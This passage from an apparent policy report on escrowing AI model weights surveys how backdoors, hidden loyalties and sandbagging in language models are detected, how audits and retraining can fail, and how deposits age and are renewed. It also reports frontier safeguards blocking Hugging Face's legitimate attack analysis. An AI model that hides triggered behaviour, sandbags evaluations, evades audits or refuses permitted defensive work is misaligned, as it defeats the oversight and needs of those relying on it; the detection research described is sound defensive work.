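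Even in the linear case, the basic method guarantees an answer within δ of the right one for n input variables only if most of the model's own answers are within δ/20n. Goldwasser and colleagues call their results preliminary. The theorems do not extend to an escrowed language model, because nobody knows a simple rule that leads from a request for a computer program to the right program.

The 2022 paper suggests averaging a classifier's answers over slightly altered copies of the input. This neutralises backdoors that rely on small changes if the true answer varies smoothly. A trainer who knows how large the alterations will be can design the backdoor to need a bigger change. The paper also considers proofs of training, which would help against these backdoors only if they also covered the random numbers used in training. In an escrow, the beneficiary could contribute to those numbers before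 training starts.

### How well detectors have worked

Much recent work on detection follows a 2024 Anthropic study of "sleeper agents". Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recounts that the study's models behaved normally until a particular marker appeared in the prompt, and that several kinds of safety training failed to remove the backdoor.

Microsoft's scanner uses three signs to look for backdoor triggers without knowing the phrase or the payload in advance. First, poisoned models tend to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor, and repeat parts of them when given only the markers that begin a conversation. Second, when the trigger is present, the model processes it almost separately from the rest of the prompt, and its output becomes much more predictable. Third, approximate versions of the trigger also tend to work, so the scanner doesn't have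 to find the exact phrase.

AI News (2026) reports that the scanner was tested on 47 poisoned models and 13 clean ones. It raised no false alarms on the clean models, but with so few of them, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as a fifth. It caught 36 of the 41 poisoned models that gave a fixed response to the trigger. The other six poisoned models wrote insecure code when triggered, and the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most of them, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters, far fewer than a frontier model.

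Triggers that depend on a topic or a tone are harder to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's first step on a model whose backdoor responds to an obsession with Harry Potter. Only one of 512 unprompted samples was related to Harry Potter, and it would not have set off the backdoor.

A model's activations may show when a backdoor is taking effect, even if nobody knows the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites work with linear probes, which are simple formulas that turn activations into a warning score. The probes detected when sleeper-agent models were about to misbehave, with an AUC above 0.99. The paper cautions that the signal may be missing in other model families, or when a backdoor has been trained to evade a known probe.

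If the trigger is known, investigators can also look for the mechanism inside the model that responds to it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that continued English text in French or German after a trigger. Certain patterns in the activations distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. Switching off some patterns suppressed the language change, but the patterns that indicated a trigger were not always the ones that controlled the response.

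Finding hidden loyalties and habits takes a broader search than finding a single trigger. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret geopolitical loyalty, and trained them not to admit it. An AI investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and then made ten guesses at its hidden behaviour, succeeding if any guess was right.

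The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of its runs using only ordinary conversation, and in 58.0% with the best tool, which had a second AI system write varied passages for the model to continue as plain text. The gain was largest for models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and largely disappeared for models that had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against confession. Tools that read or altered the activations helped less overall, and one meant to make the models more honest lowered success to 22.3%.

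These figures are not very reassuring for a beneficiary. A stronger investigator might do better, but ten guesses is generous. Every model in the benchmark had a hidden behaviour, so the results also do not show how often the investigator would wrongly flag a clean model.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an AISI contest on sandbagging that included clean models. A red team prepared two password-locked models and three harmless ones, some of which had odd habits meant to arouse suspicion. Without their passwords, the locked models imitated a real but weaker model. A blue team had 160 person-hours to find the locked models by reading answers, trying different prompts and probing activations.

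It classified one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three harmless models, and the only model it declared fit for use was a sandbagger. After receiving another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, it classified two of the five correctly.

One of the harmless models was a small model padded with layers that did nothing, similar to the padded deposits that Gong and colleagues' attack makes possible. The blue team was 95% sure this model was sandbagging, but it was just weak. In an escrow, a weak model that looks large would be grounds for complaint even if it wasn't sandbagging.

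Training on a single correct worked example of a task restored the sandbaggers' full performance on that task, but training on other tasks didn't work. Training sometimes improved harmless models too, so an improvement did not prove sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues caution that password-locked models may be easier to restore than models that underperform for other reasons.

A simpler test comes from psychologists who look for patients faking memory loss. Someone who guesses every answer should get about 25 of 100 four-option questions right. A score of 10 would happen by luck less than once in a thousand attempts, so it suggests the person knows the answers and is avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tried this test on small language models told to underperform, but the models favoured certain answer positions instead of avoiding the right answers. *Option-Order Randomisation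 Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) notes that a sophisticated model could imitate a weaker model's accuracy and spread of answers.

### Which tests can run before release

| Test | What the tester needs | When it can run |
|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks with different stated users | Outputs | Before release, through the public service |
| Below-chance scores | Outputs | Before release, through the public service |
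| AuditBench's best tool | Outputs, and control over the conversation format | Before release, if the service accepts plain text; otherwise in an enclosure |
| Linear probes | Activations | In an enclosure, or after release |
| Microsoft's scanner | Weights and tokenizer | In an enclosure, or after release |
| Training on a correct example | Weights that the tester may change | In an enclosure, on a copy that both sides see destroyed, or after release |
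| Kaneko's reconstruction | Weights and examples of triggering inputs | Usually only after an attack |

Tests of outputs need few resources and no permission, but they reveal only behavior triggered by inputs the tester thinks to try. Tests inside an enclosure need the depositor's consent, and only an agreed result may leave. That restriction works for a scanner that gives a score, but not for a human investigator who wants to read strange answers and follow them up. The parties could instead run an AI investigator like AuditBench's inside the enclosure and release only its short list of guesses, after the depositor has checked that the list contains no weights.

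As with exam questions, the beneficiary should choose its tests only after the depositor has published the roots. The depositor would still have to see the chosen program before it ran, but by then could no longer change the model.

### Precautions after release

A beneficiary that cannot rule out a backdoor can still make one hard to use. It should run the model without an internet connection and keep it from acting on important systems without human approval. It should also use separate copies for outside documents and sensitive work, so that a trigger hidden in a foreign report can reach only a copy that can do little damage. Another model could also reword outside text before the escrowed model reads it. This would break up many fixed trigger phrases but would not help against a trigger that depends on the topic. The rewording would have to be thorough, because Microsoft found that partial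 triggers often work.

The beneficiary could retrain the model on correct examples of each kind of work it cares about. This might restore hidden ability, and is unlikely to do much harm if no ability is hidden. Retraining is less certain to remove a backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that targeted latent adversarial training improved backdoor removal in the models tested and did not require knowing the trigger. This method disturbs a model's activations to provoke bad behaviour and trains the model to behave well despite the disturbance.

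However, Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that a trainer can rebuild any neural network so that the standard method of further training leaves it unchanged. A model that could not learn anything new would look suspicious, but a trainer might protect only the part that contains the backdoor. Retraining can also make the model worse at other work, so every round requires new tests.

Linear probes could monitor the model's activations while it runs. Even a good probe would raise many false alarms if triggers are rare. If one request in a million contained a trigger and the probe wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary requests, staff would see about 10,000 false alarms for each request that contained a trigger. Probes are therefore more useful for deciding which answers another system should check than for blocking requests.

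That other system could be a model from a different developer. It could review important code, or do the same task independently so that staff can compare the results. A weaker reviewer will miss some subtle flaws, and two models may share a fault if both learned from the same poisoned documents. It can also be hard to establish that two models are independent. The Manhattan Institute reports that the White House science adviser accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable, which means training K3 to imitate Fable's answers. If the accusation is true, K3 would be a less independent check on an escrowed copy of Fable, although a backdoor that was never triggered during distillation would probably not have carried over.

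The beneficiary should also log all of the model's inputs and outputs. If an attack succeeds, the log may contain the triggering inputs that Kaneko's method needs, and investigators could use them to find out what else triggers the backdoor.

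## How a deposit ages and how it can be renewed

A deposit loses value even if nothing in the vault changes, because developers keep releasing better models. How quickly it loses value determines how often the parties should repeat the sealing and how long the deposit stays ahead of models that anyone can download.

### How fast a sealed model falls behind

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch set the index's arbitrary scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) a score of 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) a score of 150. The highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, based on data collected up to September 2026. An earlier Epoch estimate, which starts in April 2024, is 15 points a year.

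At either rate, a sealed copy of the best model trails the best model available six months later by about 7 points. Epoch AI says that when it launched the index, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling in the length of task a model could complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need. If that still holds, the best model after six months can handle tasks about 2.6 times as long as the sealed one can.

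A sealed model can still do everything it could do on the day it was sealed, but its advantage over the alternatives shrinks. GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. Since February 2024 the lead has changed 17 times, and the median leader has held it for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* (mid-2026).

### When a free download is as good

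Without an escrow, a state that lost access to a closed model would probably turn to the best open-weight one. Between January and May 2026, open-weight models lagged behind the best closed models by four months on average, according to Epoch AI. A deposit more than four months old may therefore offer no more general capability than the best open-weight model.

The four-month figure is based on a lenient standard, because Epoch counts an open model as caught up unless the closed one is significantly better. Requiring a higher score lengthens the lag to six months. The average gap in the same period was 8 points, which takes nearly seven months to cover at 14 points a year.

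How long a closed model stays ahead of open ones varies because strong open models arrive irregularly. In Epoch's September data, the open model Kimi K3 scores 157.3. It overtook GPT-5.2 Pro seven months after that model's release and GPT-5.3 Codex after five months. No open model had overtaken GPT-5.4 Pro by 1 September, almost six months after its release. A beneficiary's sealed copy of GPT-5.2 Pro would have been ahead of every open model on 15 July 2026 and more than two points behind Kimi K3 the next day.

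Estimates of how far open models trail closed ones vary by index. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, on which the open model GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4 only 3.4 months after GPT-5.4 came out. On Epoch's index, GLM-5.2 scores below Gemini 3 Pro, which was seven months old at the time.

The lag also differs from the average for some kinds of work. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that GLM-5.2 performed like a four-month-old Claude model on narrow cyber tasks, but like a seven-month-old one on long simulated attacks. A sealed model could therefore stay valuable for cyber defence after losing its general lead. However, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports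 that Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 tests that Moonshot published, although Moonshot chose the tests.

Epoch suspects that open-weight developers tune their models more aggressively to public tests, which would make the true gap larger. Its index can also undervalue specialised models. For example, a sealed model that excels at protein design might score low yet have no open equivalent.

A weaker model that a user controls can still be more useful than a stronger one that refuses to help. After AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, safeguards on frontier models blocked the company's requests for help analysing the attack. According to the Manhattan Institute, Hugging Face's staff completed the analysis with GLM-5.2 on their own servers.

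An old deposit may also be an expensive way to get ordinary performance. In 2025, Epoch found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier models within a year. A beneficiary that opened a year-old deposit might need a server with eight data-centre chips to match what a model on a good desktop computer could do. But developers are not obliged to keep publishing open models, and a deposit would keep its advantage for longer if they stopped.

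### Other ways a deposit goes out of date

A model's built-in knowledge ends with its training data, so a copy sealed for two years will lack information about recent elections, laws and programming libraries. A search tool can supply much of this if the beneficiary has one that works without the depositor.

Missing security fixes are more dangerous, because flaws in the sealed serving software become public as its makers repair them. In Epoch's October 2026 research, GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the updates. It did this for six releases, at about $1,000 each. Software from a vault could lack several years of fixes.

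The depositor can update the serving software without touching the weights or the key. It publishes a new hash for each update, and the beneficiary tests the update on its practice model. The vault should also keep the original software, in case an update changes the model's answers. Old software may fail on new chips, so the beneficiary should repeat part of the restoration drill whenever it replaces its hardware.

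A deposit can go out of date while the product keeps its name. Epoch lists two versions of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which scored 149.2 in April 2026 and 155.2 in August, a difference equal to about five months of progress at the frontier. Updates can also make a model worse. GPT-4's June 2023 version scored about four points below the March version, although the margins of error overlap. Neither update would trigger a new deposit under an agreement that requires one only when the name changes, but both would if the agreement required one whenever the model's identity hash changed.

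### Gathering evidence before retirement

Developers eventually withdraw old models from service. Anthropic does so to free capacity for new ones, and acknowledges in *Model deprecations* that researchers lose access for comparative studies. In October 2025 it promised customers at least 60 days' notice and warned that requests after the retirement date would fail. It retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. Paying users can still use that model through Anthropic's chat service, but a beneficiary cannot count on such an exception.

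Once the service has gone, the deposit can be compared only with answers saved while the service was running. If the beneficiary has saved them, the sealed model can process the same prompts in an enclosure years later. The depositor should seal the matching system prompts, templates and hidden reasoning when the answers are recorded, because this material may also disappear.

As with exam questions, the depositor has to log its roots before the recording begins, or it could train a worse model to imitate the saved answers.

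If the comparison takes place after the model is retired and some answers don't fit, nobody can send further prompts to find out whether a router, a filter or a different model produced them. The parties should therefore finish the comparison before retirement if they can.

A beneficiary should start recording on the day of release, because sixty days' notice leaves little time to arrange an enclosure, and a government order may allow no notice, as happened in June 2026.

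### What developers promise to keep

In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it releases publicly, and of every model it puts to significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Haggstrom, in *On model weight preservation*, quotes Anthropic's explanation that the cost of keeping models in service is roughly proportional to the number of models. Storing the weights takes only disk space. The commentator Zvi (2025), in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, called these steps better than anything he had seen elsewhere.

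The promise gives foreign governments no right to the weights. An order that cut off access to a model would probably cut off access to its archive too, and the promise lasts only as long as the company does. For an escrow, the promise is mainly useful as a backup, since the depositor could seal a retired model again if the custodians lost the deposit.

Outsiders can't check that the archive is intact. The developer could let them check by publishing a root for each model at retirement and recomputing it before witnesses every few years. Anthropic hopes to make past models publicly available again but hasn't set a date.

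### Three ways to schedule renewal

The agreement can require a new deposit at fixed intervals, after each release, or once the deposit trails the deployed model by more than an agreed margin. Anthropic's releases between September 2025 and August 2026 give a rough test of these rules. Each gap in this table is the difference in Epoch's September scores between the best sealed model and the best one on general release. For the rules with a deadline, the calculation starts with Claude Opus 4.1 in the vault and assumes the depositor takes the full 30 days each time.

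| When a new deposit is due | Sealings in the year | Largest gap | What the beneficiary checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 1 January and 1 July | 2 | 12.5 points | Calendar |
| Within 30 days of every release | 10 | 6.6 points | Release announcements |
| Within 30 days of each release that sets a company record | 6 | 6.6 points | Announcements and scores |
| Within 30 days of a release more than 5 points above the deposit | 3 | 7.5 points | Announcements and scores |

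A fixed renewal interval is the easiest rule to check, but its worst gap was 12.5 points, much larger than the 7 points that average progress would suggest. The January deposit would have contained Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 150.0, and Fable 5 reached 162.5 in June. A depositor could also release its best new model the day after a renewal and wait six months to seal it.

Sealing every release wastes effort on small, cheap models that nobody would choose in an emergency. The identity hash would help settle disputes about minor updates, because the parties could use it to check whether the served weights have changed. They would still have to decide which changes are large enough to matter.

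The capability rule did nearly as well with three sealings as the release rules did with six or ten, but it depends on uncertain measurements. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 5.01 points above Opus 4.5, just over the 5-point limit, and Epoch's 90% range for Opus 4.6's score is more than 3 points wide. Scores also change when Epoch recalculates the index. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell from 156.6 in the May data to 154.6 in September.

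The agreement should therefore name the tester and specify which edition of the scores counts. Epoch scores a model only once it has at least four test results, so the agreement should also require the depositor to give the tester access promptly. A maximum age of six months would cover any period without a usable score.

A single test score may not identify the model a beneficiary needs. Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 found 10.2% more software vulnerabilities than Opus 5.5 on one Anthropic test, but that the two models scored roughly the same on the company's other tests. A beneficiary that mainly wants help with cyber defence should tie renewal to cyber tests.

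None of the four rules would have helped in June 2026, because the suspension came before any of their deadlines. Opus 4.8, which customers could still use, was better than anything the rules would have put in the vault by then. A beneficiary that wants protection from the first day needs a stricter rule that bars the depositor from offering a new model to customers until the custodians have the sealed copy. This might delay a launch by a week or two, which developers in close competition would strongly resist.

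### Missed deposits and internal models

A public log makes it easy to prove that a deposit is late. Each entry contains the model's identity hash, both roots and the date, and a custodian countersigns it after receiving and rehashing the ciphertext. Fable 5.1 came out on 1 September 2026, so under a 30-day rule its entry would be due by 1 October. If the log had no entry for the model on 2 October, the depositor would be in breach and could not insert a backdated one later.

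A Merkle proof can show that an entry is present, but not that one is missing. To find a missing entry, someone has to read all the depositor's entries, which takes a few minutes if there are a dozen a year. In months when no deposit is due, the depositor should also sign a statement saying so. A missing statement would be a breach, and a false one would carry the depositor's signature.

These checks matter because a depositor could weaken the escrow by not renewing the deposit. If it planned to cut off access, it could stop renewing six months earlier, and by the cutoff the sealed model might be no better than a freely available one. The agreement could let the beneficiary open the existing deposit after, say, two missed deadlines. That would be harsh if the delay were honest, so the depositor would need a grace period and a way to appeal.

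The public can't use the log to spot a missing deposit for a model it doesn't know exists. Epoch warns that leading developers don't always release their most capable models. Mediasat gives an example of internal use in which Fable 5.2 agents took 30 hours to rewrite the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a form that a computer can check. An earlier research version of Claude had needed 11 days. A rule tied to public releases would not have covered that research version while it remained inside the company.

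Models with limited release are a borderline case. AISI says Anthropic's Mythos Preview is one of two models with some of the largest jumps in cyber capability it has observed, but Epoch's September table has no score for Mythos Preview.

A depositor could reasonably argue for excluding internal models, because escrow replaces access the beneficiary used to have, and the beneficiary never had access to those models. If the parties want to include them, they could borrow Anthropic's phrase "significant internal use" and require a signed list of hashes for all such models. An auditor could compare the list with the depositor's computing records. The depositor could still hide a model by splitting up those records, and the beneficiary would then probably have to rely on an employee to report it.

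### The price of frequent renewal

Every renewal repeats the sealing ceremony and at least some of the checks. If a ceremony occupies twenty people for a week, it might cost $200,000, including travel and equipment. That is small compared with the cost of a frontier model, so the depositor will worry more about the weights being exposed, because each ceremony puts its newest weights on another machine while foreign witnesses are in the building.

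Suppose each sealing has a 0.5% chance of leaking the weights, and the risks are independent. The chance of at least one leak after n sealings is:

1 − 0.995^n

If each sealing has a 0.5% chance of causing a leak, a figure used only for illustration, the six-monthly rule's 10 sealings over five years give a 5% chance of a leak. Over the same period, the capability rule gives 7% at three sealings a year, and sealing ten releases a year gives 22%. The comparison favours the capability rule because it is only slightly riskier than the six-monthly rule and greatly reduces the largest gap.

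The parties can save effort by running a full restoration drill only when the model's design or software changes substantially. Other renewals would still need a comparison with the service and either spot decryption or a cryptographic proof, because a depositor that was honest last time may not be honest now.

The custodians should keep the old deposit until the new one has passed its checks. They can then destroy their shares of the old key, so they have fewer secrets to guard. Nobody can prove that a custodian kept no copy of its share. But if five of seven shares are needed to open the deposit, it becomes unreadable once any three custodians have destroyed every copy of their shares.

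### Publishing older weights on a schedule

Some countries might prefer a simpler arrangement in which developers publish their models after a delay. In October 2026 the Manhattan Institute proposed giving American developers the antitrust protection they want so that they can cooperate against security threats and the copying of their models. In return, the developers would release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent risk evaluations. The Institute notes that the leading laboratories don't publish even their older models, partly because they fear competitors will train on them.

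Scheduled release avoids most of the problems with escrow because there is no key to lose and no hidden file to verify, and thousands of outsiders can test the model and repair its software. A later government order could stop future releases but not recall copies that foreign users had already downloaded.

The delay has to be short for this to replace an access escrow. If the frontier advances 14 points a year, a model published after twelve months would be 14 points behind, while the best open models in early 2026 were only 8 behind. To match them, a developer would have to publish its best model within about seven months. The Institute concedes that it may be hard to find models that are good enough to beat the Chinese alternatives, safe to publish and not a threat to the developer's business. A developer could also meet the proposal's terms by publishing a separate open-weight version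 and keeping its deployed model private. The most capable cyber models might never pass the risk evaluation, but an escrow could still hold them for a government.

A country could use escrow for the newest model and publication for older ones. If the developer published the same weights it had sealed, along with their salts, anyone could recompute the plaintext root and check whether the old deposit had been genuine. The custodians could also open the old ciphertext with their real key shares, since the weights would no longer be secret. A depositor that expected this would have to weigh the benefit of sealing a fake against near-certain discovery a year or two later.
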